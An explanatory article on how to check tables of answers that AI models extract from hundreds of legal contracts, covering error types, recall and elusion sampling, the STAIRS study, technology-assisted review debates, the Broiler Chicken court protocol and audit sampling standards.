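# Checking AI answers extracted from hundreds of legal documents when no one can read them all

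## What has to be checked, and why spot checks mislead

Bulk extraction means answering the same questions about every document in a large set, usually in a table with a row per document and a column per question. Lawyers did this by hand long before AI models could help. When one company buys another, the buyer's lawyers go through the seller's contracts and note when each one ends, which law governs it and whether the other party can cancel if the business changes hands. The same kind of table can hold facts from statutes or the documents in a court case.

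AI models have made reading legal documents fast and cheap. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models 26 questions about each of 24 public contracts. Each contract took the models between one and a half and six minutes on average and cost 15 to 46 US cents.

Checking the answers is still slow. A company that asks 25 questions about each of 400 supplier contracts gets 10,000 answers. If a person needs two minutes to open the source and confirm one answer, checking them all takes about 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work. Few people who turned to a model to save time will do that. The rest have to judge from a small part of the table whether the whole table is complete, with nothing missed, and whether each answer is faithful, meaning that its source document supports it.

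A system can read the 400 contracts in three ways, each with its own weaknesses. It can give the model the full text of many contracts at once (long-context reading), search for the passages most likely to matter and show the model only those (retrieval), or give the model one contract at a time and have it answer all the questions about that contract before moving to the next. The choice depends largely on size. The contracts that Lincoln and colleagues drew on ran from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text), so 400 similar contracts would total 4 to 40 million tokens.

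### How an answer can fail

Six kinds of failure matter for the 10,000 answers:

- A missed clause. One column is for every clause that restricts competition. A contract has three of them and the table lists two.
- A false "not found". The cell for change of control reads "not found", but the contract deals with the subject on page 41, under the heading "Assignment".
- A wrong value. The table gives a notice period of 30 days, which is the deadline for paying invoices. The notice period is 90 days.
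- An invented value. The contract leaves the annual fee to a later order form, and the table gives a figure anyway.
- A right value tied to the wrong passage. New York law does govern the contract, but the citation leads to a clause about postal addresses.
- A faithful answer from a superseded document. The 2019 contract caps liability at $1 million and the table repeats this correctly. An amendment from 2022, filed elsewhere, raised the cap to $5 million.

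Omissions are the main problem in long documents. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 extraction systems on 370 business documents and found that on long ones the systems mostly dropped whole records instead of misreading them. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages to 27.9% on documents of more than fifty. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, whose own product came first, so the ranking deserves some caution. The pattern of omissions is easier to trust because it appeared across many competing systems.

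The rate of false "not found" answers varies widely between models. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on CUAD, a public collection of contracts in which trained law students marked the clauses under lawyers' supervision. When a contract did contain a relevant clause, the share of wrong "no related clause" answers ranged from about 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31% for a compressed version of a small open model. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the exact figures are out of date. A system that nearly always returns something will have a low rate of false "not found" answers, even if much of what it returns is wrong. One small model, Gemma 3 4B, never gave a false "not found" answer but came near the bottom for correctness.

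The opposite mistake is to return text when the answer is not in the contract. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) reports that 2,938 of the 4,182 questions in CUAD's test set, or 70%, have no answer. Tekin tested an older model, with settings chosen to miss as few answers as possible, and it returned text for 45% of those questions. If the 400 supplier contracts are similar to CUAD, about 7,000 of the 10,000 cells should read "not found".

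Wrong values cluster in certain columns. On a scale where 1 is perfect, every model that Lincoln and colleagues tested scored at least 0.97 on the names of the parties, but none scored above 0.70 on the total value of the contract or above 0.48 on its annual value. Some of that gap probably comes from strict marking, because the researchers did not convert amounts into a common format before comparing them. Even so, one column can be close to perfect while another is unusable, and an average over all columns hides this.

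Citations can also be wrong. The best system in the test by Zhang and colleagues scored 84.9% when it had to give the right value and the right page, but only 46.4% when it had to mark the right words on the page. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXI, a system that the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS built with a law firm. LEXI labels each answer as exact, inferred or not found, and highlights a supporting quotation only if it can find those words in the document. This check catches made-up quotations, but not genuine ones that have nothing to do with the answer.

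Superseded documents are the hardest case, because an answer taken from one will still match its source. To catch the error, the reviewer needs to know that a later document exists. Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025), in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*, call this sort of information critical for legal work. A ruling that fits a query perfectly may be worth little because a later one overturned it. Contracts similarly need a reliable link between each agreement and its amendments, which Hübers and colleagues list among the functions they still plan to build.

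### Why clicking on citations says nothing about recall

Scoring any of this requires reference answers, usually an expert's, against which the output counts as right or wrong. Lincoln and colleagues had at least two lawyers review every contract, and a senior lawyer settled their disagreements. Suppose the company had reference answers for only the change-of-control column, and that 80 of the 400 contracts have such a clause.

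| | Contract has the clause | Contract has no such clause | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table gives a clause | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Table reads "not found" | 20 | 316 | 336 |
| Total | 80 | 320 | 400 |

Recall is the share of relevant documents that the system found, here 60 of the 80 contracts that have the clause, or 75%. Precision is the share of the documents it returned that are relevant, here 60 of 64, or 94%. Prevalence, which lawyers call richness, is the share of all documents that are relevant, here 80 of 400, or 20%. Elusion is the share of the documents the system set aside as irrelevant that are actually relevant, here 20 of 336, or 6%.

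Reading an elusion of 6% as a recall of 94% is a common error, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026). Three of its five authors work for Relativity, which sells document-review software, but the point is simple arithmetic. In the paper's example, a million documents include 100,000 relevant ones, and a review sets 900,000 aside. Because that pile is so large, if even 5% of it is relevant, the review has missed 45,000 relevant documents and its recall is 55%.

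Most people check such a table by clicking on some of the citations to see whether the passages support the answers. Someone who opened all 64 citations in the change-of-control column would find the 4 wrong answers and know the precision exactly. But they would not find any of the 20 contracts where the system overlooked the clause, because a cell marked "not found" has no citation. If the system had overlooked 60 clauses instead of 20, recall would be 50%, and the check would give the same result.

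Checking a "not found" means reading the contract. A 10,000-token contract is about 7,500 words and takes perhaps half an hour to read, while a long one takes most of a day. Two minutes per answer is therefore generous for the 3,000 or so cells where something was found, but far too little for the rest.

### What a random sample proves

In a better spot check, a reviewer numbers the 10,000 cells, has a spreadsheet draw 59 at random, and checks each one properly, including those that read "not found". If 5% of the table were wrong, each draw would have a 95% chance of landing on a correct answer, and the chance of 59 correct answers in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.85%. So if all 59 are right, the reviewer can in this sense be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the answers are wrong.

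That still allows for nearly 500 bad answers. Lowering the limit to 1%, or 100 bad answers, takes 299 clean checks. The rule of three gives roughly the same limits by dividing 3 by the number of clean checks. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use this rule to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. How low the limit should be depends on how much harm a mistake could do. For a medical device, Quality Magazine suggests 299 defect-free samples where the risk to patients is high, 59 where it is medium and 29 where it is low.

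The same calculation shows the limits of small tests of AI systems. An expert compared 41 of LEXI's answers with reference answers, and all 41 matched. Even if those answers were drawn at random, the result would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%, or about 700 wrong answers in a table of 10,000. Hübers and colleagues themselves call the sample too small for a robust estimate.

One mistake among the 59 sampled cells raises the limit from 5% to about 8%. Correcting that cell does not lower the limit, because the sample was meant to measure errors in the other 9,941. It is also not fair to keep drawing new samples until one has no mistakes.

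All of this depends on every answer having the same chance of being picked. People who spot-check a table usually start with the first rows or with contracts they know well. The first 59 answers cover fewer than three contracts, and the familiar contracts are likely to be the easy ones. For example, 320 of the 400 contracts might follow the company's own template, with the system getting 1% of the answers wrong. The other 80 might be on the suppliers' own forms, some of them bad scans, with 20% of the answers wrong. The table would then have 480 wrong answers, 400 of them in the supplier contracts. Someone who checked 59 answers from the template contracts would have a 55% chance of seeing no mistakes. If they checked 59 answers picked at random from the whole table, the chance would be between 5% and 6%.

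A low error rate per answer can also sound better than it is, because people act on whole contracts and each contract here has 25 answers. If 1% of the answers are wrong and the mistakes fall independently, about 22% of the contracts have at least one. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports the same kind of gap in a test where GPT-5 got 95% of the individual fields right but only 70% of the documents entirely right. In another test, on personal data, the figures were 98% and 46%.

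A random sample of the whole table helps least with rare clauses. If 8 of the 400 contracts leave the company's liability uncapped and the system overlooks all 8, recall is zero for what may be the most important question. Yet this adds only 8 wrong answers to a table of 10,000, and a random sample of 299 would miss all of them nearly four times in five. Liu and colleagues did find scores close to zero on uncapped liability for both of the models they compared clause by clause. In Tekin's test, only one of the 102 contracts had a clause on depositing source code with a third party. The system returned nothing for any of them, so it was right about 101 contracts but had a recall of zero.

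The remedy is to sample the "not found" answers to the important questions separately, which is roughly what a court ordered in the Broiler Chicken litigation. This takes more checks than people expect. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with 500,000 documents, of which 2% are relevant. Reviewers read 1,500 of the documents that the system had judged irrelevant and find 10 relevant ones. Estimated recall is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that the sample leaves plausible, runs from 41% to 83%. The interval is wide because reviewers found only 10 relevant documents, and only a larger sample would narrow it.

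## The 1985 STAIRS study: lawyers who thought they had found most of the evidence

In the late 1970s a group of engineering contractors faced a $237 million lawsuit over the construction of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system. One of the defendants kept its evidence, just under 40,000 documents or about 350,000 pages, in IBM's search system STAIRS. Two information scientists, David Blair and M. E. Maron, measured how much of the relevant evidence the company's lawyers could find with it. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), they reported that the lawyers were finding about 20% of it but believed they were finding more than 75%.

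STAIRS held the full text of every document and returned those that contained the words a user typed, alone or in combination. The two principal defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into queries. The lawyer behind each request read the printed results and marked each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant. If the results fell short, the paralegal revised the query and tried again. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found enough, which meant more than 75% of the relevant documents. The lawyers set this threshold themselves and considered all of that 75% essential to the defense.

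These were good conditions for a search. In *STAIRS Redux*, a look back at the study, Blair (1996) recalled that the same four people had spent a year selecting the 40,000 documents from a larger set, so they had seen every one before.

### How the researchers estimated what was missing

Precision was easy to work out from the lawyers' marks, and it averaged 79% over the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored (they used the other 11 to check their methods). Recall was much harder to work out because someone had to find relevant documents that the searches had missed.

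A typical request had only 100 to 200 relevant documents in the whole file, so a random sample was of little help, as it is with rare contract clauses. The researchers tried one as a control and found no missed documents in it.

So the researchers looked where missed documents were likely to be. A query that required four particular words would miss documents containing only three of them, though many of those were probably about the same subject. Documents missing exactly one of the words form four groups, one for each missing word. Those missing two form six more, and those missing three another four, so a four-word query has 14 groups to search, with no document in more than one. They also added synonyms. They drew random samples from the groups and gave them to the lawyers, who marked the documents without knowing that their searches had missed them.

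Recall on individual requests ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and only one of the 40 reached the 75% the lawyers had demanded. The average of 20% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, judging by how much the requests varied. The true figure was probably lower, because the method could not count relevant documents outside the groups.

### Why the lawyers could not tell

The searches missed many relevant documents because those documents didn't contain the search terms. One request concerned an accident, and the paralegals searched for that word along with some names. Blair and Maron found other documents that called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty". They also found minutes of a meeting that opened with someone remarking that everyone knew why they were there. In another case they found five different names for a single device. They ran out of time after more than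 40 hours of searching, and they suspected there were more names to find.

The size of the file made this worse. Some words appeared in more than 10,000 documents, so the searchers added more words to get a manageable number, and each extra word excluded some relevant documents. A search finds a relevant document only if the searcher thinks of each word in the query and the document contains it. A five-word query therefore depends on ten conditions. If each has an independent 70% chance of being met, the query would find 0.7 to the power of 10, or less than 3%, of the relevant documents.

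The lawyers could not have known this from their results. About four in five of the documents they read were relevant, as you would expect from a successful search. Blair uses the term "fallacy of abundance" for the mistake of thinking that little is left to find because you have already found a lot. He takes it from Don Swanson, an early researcher in the field, who wrote about it in 1960. Blair and Maron checked whether the lawyers were mistaking precision for recall. Precision was somewhat higher, at 85%, when the lawyers accepted the first results without revision, but the difference could have been due to chance.

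Knowing the case did not help much either. The lawyers sometimes said they remembered more relevant documents than they had found, but after more searching they always came to believe that they had their 75%. They remembered the gist of a document but not its wording. When the lawyers ran five of the searches themselves, their recall averaged 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could again have been due to chance.

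Maureen Dostert and Diane Kelly found the same gap in a 2009 experiment cited in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011). Most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, but average recall was 7%.

### Objections to the study

The main critic was Gerard Salton, a computer scientist who had run some of the early tests of automatic text search. In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, Salton (1986) argued that 20% recall is normal for narrow queries and that the lawyers could have found more of the relevant documents by accepting more irrelevant ones. Medlars, a medical search service with over 700,000 articles indexed by hand, showed this trade-off. Its narrow searches had 19% recall and 80% precision, while its broad searches had 89% recall and 20% precision but required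 users to look through 500 to 600 articles. Salton also pointed out that Blair and Maron had recommended a manual index without comparing STAIRS with one.

Blair and Maron had already answered part of this. Some combination of words would in principle retrieve almost any set of documents, but they likened this to a locksmith who sells a combination lock and leaves the customer to work out the combination. Salton seems right that the study did not show full-text search to be worse than the alternatives. But his criticism does not address the lawyers' overestimate of how much they had found, which matters because a lawyer who thinks a search has already found 75% of the relevant documents has no reason to broaden it.

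Another objection is that the study covered only one lawsuit and one system. Blair replied that IBM used to bring potential customers to see this installation, where the same lawyers and paralegals demonstrated it, and that a later study of searches for court decisions had similarly poor results. That makes a freak result unlikely, but it doesn't mean the 20% figure applies to other systems. An AI model that reads every contract in full does not depend on someone guessing the right words, so its recall may be far higher. But its user, like the lawyers, has only the returned results to judge it by.

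The sampling can also be criticized because the researchers looked in promising places and could not extrapolate to the whole file. This bias makes STAIRS look better, since any relevant documents they overlooked would lower its recall further. Blair notes that in recall studies generally, a lazy evaluator finds few missed documents and so reports a high score. Someone who tests a "not found" answer with a quick word search of the contract may likewise overlook the missed text and judge the answer correct.

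### Would reading everything have worked?

The traditional alternative was to have people read every document. Grossman and Cormack compared this with technology-assisted review, in which software learns from human decisions to predict which documents are responsive. Responsive documents are those a party must hand over because they fall within a request. Grossman and Cormack used data from the 2009 Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a public document-search contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

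Eleven teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company, for documents responsive to seven mock requests. A senior lawyer for each request explained to the teams what counted as responsive. The organizers then had human reviewers read a sample of about 7,000 documents per request. The teams could appeal any decision in the sample, and the senior lawyer had the final word. The resulting decisions served as the reference answers.

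Grossman and Cormack chose the two teams they thought most likely to beat manual review: H5, a search company, and the University of Waterloo, whose team included Cormack. At Waterloo, people first searched for documents and marked them. Software that Cormack had developed for filtering spam learned from these marks and ranked the rest. People then reviewed the ranked documents from the top, taking about three seconds per document. H5 used many very narrow queries, which it refined by checking samples. On average, the two teams read 1.9% of the collection per request.

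For comparison, Grossman and Cormack worked out how the human reviewers would have scored if they had read the whole collection and judged documents as they did in the sample.

| Request | Human reviewers | Recall, manual | Recall, assisted | Precision, manual | Precision, assisted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepaid commodity deals | Law students | 76% | 78% | 5% | 91% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | Law students | 80% | 67% | 27% | 88% |
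| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 25% | 87% | 13% | 69% |
| Destruction of documents | Professionals | 37% | 76% | 26% | 84% |
| Football and gambling | Professionals | 79% | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Average | | 59% | 77% | 32% | 85% |

The difference in average precision was statistically significant, but the difference in average recall was not. Manual recall varied widely, from 25% to 80%, even though people had read every document in the sample.

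Grossman and Cormack examined 211 responsive documents that professional reviewers had rejected for the last two requests in the table. They attributed 65% of the rejections to plain error, 31% to a misreading of the instructions and only 4% to real doubt about whether the document was responsive. One reviewer looking for document destruction had rejected an email whose author planned to be shredding until 11am. Another had rejected a demand for $80 in fantasy football dues. Grossman and Cormack classified the rejections themselves, but these examples are hard to dispute.

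### How often reviewers disagree

Researchers often measure agreement by overlap, which is the number of documents both reviewers call relevant divided by the number at least one does. Grossman and Cormack cite a study by Ellen Voorhees in which professional assessors judged the same documents on 49 subjects. The overlap between any two assessors was only 42% to 49%. Voorhees concluded that a search system could not be expected to score much above 65% on both recall and precision, because people agree with one another no better than that.

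Lawyers do not seem to do better. Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot had two professional teams review the same 5,000 documents from the merger of Verizon and MCI. The overlap was 28%. That figure understates the teams' agreement because it ignores the many documents both called irrelevant. When those are counted, they agreed on about 70% of all the documents.

When reviewers disagree this much, any score depends heavily on the reference answers. The same work by one of the two teams had a recall of 77% when a senior lawyer settled the disagreements, but 49% when measured against the decisions of the lawyers who had originally reviewed the documents for the merger.

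### The defense of human review

Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020), in *Humans Against the Machines*, objected that Grossman and Cormack had compared the software's best performance with people's worst. Grossman and Cormack used results from only two of the eleven teams. The 24 sets of results from all the teams had an average recall of 41%, below the human reviewers' 59%, though this comparison is also loose because the 41% covers all seven requests and the 59% only five. People on the winning teams had also removed many of the software's mistakes by hand, so the high precision was partly their work.

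They also criticized the scoring. Only the teams could appeal, and the senior lawyers who decided the appeals knew which side each ruling would help. The teams won 90% of their appeals. The organizers sampled lightly from documents that no team had flagged, so one of these could count up to 150 times as much as another document. William Webber, an information scientist who reanalyzed the data, found that the law students' 5% precision in the table rises to 41% without this weighting.

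These points weaken the claim that software beats people, and the manual precision figures in particular deserve little trust. They give less support to the idea that people who read everything will find everything. Keeling and colleagues blame careless reviewers for many of the misses, and Webber got better results for most requests by reassigning the outliers' work to more reliable reviewers. But the two lowest recall figures come from professionals at document-review companies, and ordinary projects have careless reviewers too.

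Keeling and colleagues also ran an experiment in a real case. Lawyers reviewed documents that software had already selected, and experts then checked a sample of 1,602. The article reported that the lawyers' review had raised precision from 81% to 96% and lowered recall by less than three percentage points. In *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, a reply named after the article it disputes, Grossman and Cormack (2021) showed that these figures could not be right. They added that both halves of the comparison used software, so the experiment could not measure how well people do when they read everything.

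In *Humans Against the Machines*, a 2021 follow-up with the same main title, Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues admitted the miscalculation but stood by their conclusions. In the corrected figures, the lawyers' review raised precision from 78% to 86% and lowered recall from 75% to 72%. The lawyers rejected 218 documents in the sample, and the experts judged 57 of them, about a quarter, to be responsive. The review could not raise recall because the lawyers saw only the software's selections, so they could reject responsive documents but not add ones it had missed. Likewise, checking only the filled cells of a contract table cannot find answers the AI missed.

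The company therefore can't be sure such a table is complete just because a user is satisfied with it or people have reviewed every document. An expert's reference answers also contain mistakes, which distort the model's score. Suppose an expert overlooks 16 of the 80 change-of-control clauses in the 400 supplier contracts. A model that found all 80 would get a precision of 80%, because 16 of its correct answers would be marked wrong. If a second expert marks part of the sample without seeing the first one's answers, the company at least learns how much its experts disagree. Even a single expert's answers can change. The STAIRS lawyers were almost perfectly consistent when they unknowingly marked the same documents twice, but an expert in the 2026 Redgrave study changed his own coding.

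## The Broiler Chicken protocol: a court-ordered sample for measuring what was missed

In 2016 buyers of chicken began suing the largest US poultry producers, accusing them of conspiring to raise prices. Each side had to search its own files for documents the other had requested, and neither could see what the other's search had missed. The federal court in Chicago appointed Maura Grossman, co-author of the 2011 comparison of software and human reviewers, as special master, an outside expert who helps a judge run a case. Grossman wrote the rules for testing the searches. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert's *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018) made them binding on everyone in the case.

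### How the test works

A party runs the test once it believes it has found substantially all of its responsive documents. It first divides everything it collected for review into three groups:

- documents that the review identified as responsive
- documents that a person read and marked as not responsive
- documents that nobody read because the software predicted they were not responsive

The party draws 500 documents at random from the responsive group, 500 from those a person rejected and 2,000 from those nobody read, for a total of 3,000. If people read everything, there is no unread group, so the party draws 2,500 rejected documents and the total stays the same.

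An expert, who should be a lawyer familiar with the case, then reads all 3,000 documents in one mixed batch. The expert may have worked on the original review but doesn't know which group a document came from or how anyone marked it before. A reviewer who knew that every document in a batch came from the discard pile might expect to find nothing relevant.

The other side then gets a table with the group and the expert's decision for each of the 3,000 documents. It also gets a copy of every non-privileged responsive document in the sample that the party had not already handed over, so it can see what kinds of documents the review missed as well as how many.

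The party estimates recall by scaling each sample up to the size of its group. Suppose the party collected 100,000 documents. Reviewers marked 10,000 responsive and 15,000 not responsive, and nobody read the other 75,000.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive in group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked responsive | 10,000 | 500 | 450 | 9,000 |
| Marked not responsive | 15,000 | 500 | 25 | 750 |
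| Unread | 75,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 375 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,000 | 485 | 10,125 |

The review found about 9,000 of an estimated 10,125 responsive documents, so its recall is 89%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 85% to 92%. Gilbert's order does not require an interval, but one would be useful to anyone reading the estimate.

The order has no pass mark either. It describes recall of about 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but a lower figure may be good enough and a higher one may not be, depending on what the review missed. If the 1,125 missing documents are mostly copies of the same newsletter, the loss is small, but a single missing memo about price-fixing could decide the case. If the rejected and unread groups still hold a substantial number of new and important documents, the party has to continue its review and repeat the test as needed.

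The estimate also depends heavily on the expert's accuracy. If the expert wrongly marked 1% of the irrelevant documents in the unread sample as responsive, that would add about 20 documents to the 10 genuine ones. Each document in that sample stands for 37.5 in the unread group, so the estimate of missed documents would rise by about 750. Estimated recall would then fall from 89% to 83%, even though the review was no worse.

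The test is also limited to documents that remained after any earlier filtering. If a party first used search terms to shrink the collection, the 89% leaves out whatever those terms missed. Douglas Forrest, a consultant on electronic evidence, gives an example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. If search terms keep 50% of the responsive documents and the review then finds 70% of those, recall for the whole process is only 35%.

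### What a test of the unread pile leaves out

A common shortcut is to sample only the unread documents. In the example above, a party would count all 10,000 documents its reviewers marked as responsive, add the estimated 375 in the unread pile, and report a recall of 10,000 out of 10,375, or 96%. Because this treats every reviewer's decision as correct, it leaves out the 750 responsive documents that reviewers rejected, twice as many as the software missed.

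The gap can be much larger. Forrest imagines a collection of five million documents in which reviewers marked 250,000 as responsive and 750,000 as not responsive, and nobody read the other four million. If only the unread documents are sampled, estimated recall is 76%. But if 40% of the documents marked not responsive are in fact responsive, and 10% of those marked responsive are not, recall is 37%.

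Forrest has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, and chose these numbers to make a point. But ACEDS also reports on a 2024 study by Grossman and four colleagues that compared the two methods on 169,000 documents from a real review and found the same kind of error. In the cases Forrest quotes, the shortcut gave a recall of 94% where the full sample gave 65%, 91% where it gave 55%, and 67% where it gave 42%. Grossman was testing her own method against a competitor's, but the arithmetic makes the shortcut overstate recall whenever reviewers reject responsive documents. The 2026 Redgrave study found a similar gap.

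Even a perfect estimate of elusion says little about recall when relevant documents are rare. Suppose a search of 100,000 documents finds exactly half of the relevant ones and returns nothing irrelevant. Recall is 50% in every row of this table:

| Relevant documents | Found | Missed | Elusion | Relevant documents expected in a sample of 2,000 discards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11% | 222 |
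| 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2.6% | 51 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.5% | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.05% | 1 |

The search has missed half of the relevant documents, even though its elusion is only 0.5%. If there were only 100 relevant documents, more than a third of samples of 2,000 discards would contain none of the 50 it missed, and the party could report an elusion of zero.

A random sample of the whole collection doesn't rely on the shortcut's assumptions, but it too contains few relevant documents when they are rare. If 1% of the collection is relevant, a sample of 2,000 documents will contain about 20 relevant ones. If the search had found 10 of those 20, estimated recall would be 50%, with a confidence interval from about 27% to 73%. Narrowing that interval to ten percentage points either way would take about 96 relevant documents, which means reading about 9,600.

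### Rockford and Insulin Pricing

Seven months after the Broiler Chicken order, another magistrate judge in the same federal district, Iain Johnston, settled for an elusion test. The city of Rockford, Illinois, was suing the drug company Mallinckrodt over the price of Acthar, a treatment for infants with a rare seizure disorder. The two sides had agreed to search with keywords, but the plaintiffs also wanted Mallinckrodt to check a random sample of the documents that contained none of the keywords. Mallinckrodt objected to the cost but offered no evidence of it.

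Johnston sided with the plaintiffs in the *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Under federal rules, a lawyer who signs off on a set of documents certifies that it is complete to the best of their knowledge after a "reasonable inquiry". Courts do not expect perfection, but Johnston found that sampling the discards was a reasonable part of that inquiry and that its benefits outweighed its cost in a case this large. The sample needed a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of two percentage points, which requires at most about 2,400 documents.

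The precision of two percentage points applies to elusion, and Johnston's order did not require anyone to estimate recall. The order quotes an article in which a lawyer reasons that a search has produced a reasonable result if less than 5% of the discards are responsive. In the example by Ahmadia and colleagues, however, recall was 55% when 5% of the discards were responsive.

The Rockford test is more useful for improving a search than for grading it. Mallinckrodt had to hand over any responsive documents in the sample, and the two sides then had to discuss whether to add keywords. Even a few missed documents might reveal missing keywords. But the sample left out documents that contained a keyword but were rejected by a reviewer. The elusion test in *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a 2023 patent dispute, included those documents too, according to the law firm Sidley.

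The difference between the two approaches came up in *In re Insulin Pricing*, a group of lawsuits over the cost of insulin. Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits, planned to use technology-assisted review and to exclude from the validation sample any documents that had gone through its quality control. In April 2025, Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh rejected the proposed exclusion because it could make the recall figures "opaque and potentially unreliable" (eDiscovery Today, *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court*, 2025). Singh ordered Express Scripts to follow the Broiler Chicken method and sample from all the documents in the review.

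Express Scripts won on other points. Singh accepted its promise to aim for a recall of at least 70% but did not make that binding. The plaintiffs wanted the review to pause for testing once 10% or less of each new batch was responsive, but Singh preferred to let the stopping point depend on how the review went. Singh also found it too early to make Express Scripts reveal which group each sampled document came from. Without that information, the plaintiffs could not recalculate the recall estimate themselves, unlike the parties in the chicken case.

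Other courts have also used the method. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Validation Protocol Order* (2020), issued in an antitrust case about peanuts, opens in almost the same words as the validation part of the Broiler Chicken order. According to ACEDS, the court in the Uber sexual assault litigation also rejected an elusion-only test in 2024 and required samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 documents. The method is still not mandatory. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, also in 2024, the parties were still arguing over whether to measure recall or elusion, according to Sidley. They also disagreed on how precise the test should be. The plaintiffs proposed a sample of about 3,400 documents, and OpenAI proposed about 385.

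### What auditors do when a sample fails

Financial auditors have long faced a similar problem, since they cannot check every invoice a large company pays. In the United States they follow AS 2315, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, and the international counterpart is ISA 530. Under both standards, the auditor sets a limit before looking at the sample, whereas the Broiler Chicken order has no such limit.

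When auditors test whether staff followed a procedure, such as getting approval for each payment, they call this limit the tolerable error rate. It is the highest error rate at which they could still rely on the procedure. They also estimate an expected error rate, perhaps from last year's audit or a small pilot sample. The closer the expected rate is to the tolerable rate, the more items they have to check.

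For a tolerable error rate of 5% and 95% confidence, an auditor who expects no errors can check 59 items and accept no errors. At an expected error rate of about 1%, the auditor needs 93 items and can accept one error. At 2%, the auditor needs 181 items and can accept four errors, and at 3%, about 360 items and 11 errors. An auditor who expects a rate near 5% would normally skip the test, because the procedure would probably fail it.

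AS 2315 gives an example with a tolerable error rate of 5% and a sample of 60 items. If the auditor finds no errors, the risk that the true rate is above 5% is acceptably low. If the auditor finds two, the risk may be too high. Two errors in 60 is 3.3%, which is below 5%, but a true rate of up to about 10% could plausibly produce that result. People who check AI output can easily make the mistake of comparing the error rate in their sample directly with the rate they can accept.

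When a sample fails, the auditor first investigates the cause. A clerk who misunderstood an instruction has probably made the same mistake many times, while a writing error may be a one-off. If the errors have something in common, such as the same branch or month, then under ISA 530 the auditor may identify every item with that feature and check them all. The auditor can also enlarge the sample, stop relying on the procedure and test the payments in another way, or ask the company's managers to look for further errors and correct them.

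The standards also allow an auditor to treat an error as a fluke only in extremely rare cases, and only after extra work has made it highly certain that the error is not representative of the rest of the items. If the auditor cannot find the paperwork for a sampled item and has no other way to check it, the item normally counts as an error.

These rules carry over to contract tables with little change. Suppose the company can tolerate a 5% error rate in the notice-period column, and a reviewer finds two wrong answers among 60, both from contracts that put the notice period in an annex. The reviewer can then check every contract that has an annex. If the company changes its instructions to the model and runs the column again, it needs a fresh sample, because it used the old one in revising the instructions. If a sampled contract is an unreadable scan, the reviewer should count that answer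 as wrong instead of replacing the contract with an easier one.

### From documents to tables of answers

The groups in the Broiler Chicken test have rough equivalents in a table of contract answers. Filled cells are like the documents the review marked as responsive. Cells marked "not found" are like the documents a person read and rejected. Contracts the system never properly read, perhaps because a file would not open or a retrieval step skipped the relevant pages, are like the unread pile. Gilbert also required each party to disclose any files it could not process, such as encrypted ones. Making such a list for the 400 supplier contracts would take very little work.

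Most of the review time goes to the separate sample of "not found" cells. In the change-of-control column, a reviewer can check all 64 filled cells in about two hours and learn that 60 are right. If the reviewer then reads a random 84 of the other 336 contracts and finds 5 overlooked clauses, the estimate is 20 overlooked clauses across all 336. Estimated recall is then 60 out of 80, or 75%, with a confidence interval from about 59% to 88%. Reading the 84 contracts at half an hour each takes 42 hours, a full week's work for a fairly imprecise estimate about one column, so a company would do this only for the questions that matter most.

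Checking answers also differs from checking documents because answers from the same contract tend to be wrong together, while the zero-error calculation assumes that each check is independent. A bad scan or an unusual layout can spoil many answers in a contract. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the answers in a contract are either all right or all wrong. If 5% of answers are wrong overall and the correlation is 0.1, finding one wrong answer in a contract raises the chance that any other answer in it is wrong from 5% to 14.5%.

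Twenty-five answers from one contract are therefore worth less than 25 answers from different contracts. To make up for this, the reviewer multiplies the sample size by a number called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (answers checked per contract − 1) × correlation

With 25 answers per contract and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The reviewer therefore needs about 200 clean answers instead of 59, or eight whole contracts. At a correlation of 1, the design effect would be 25, and each contract would count as a single check.

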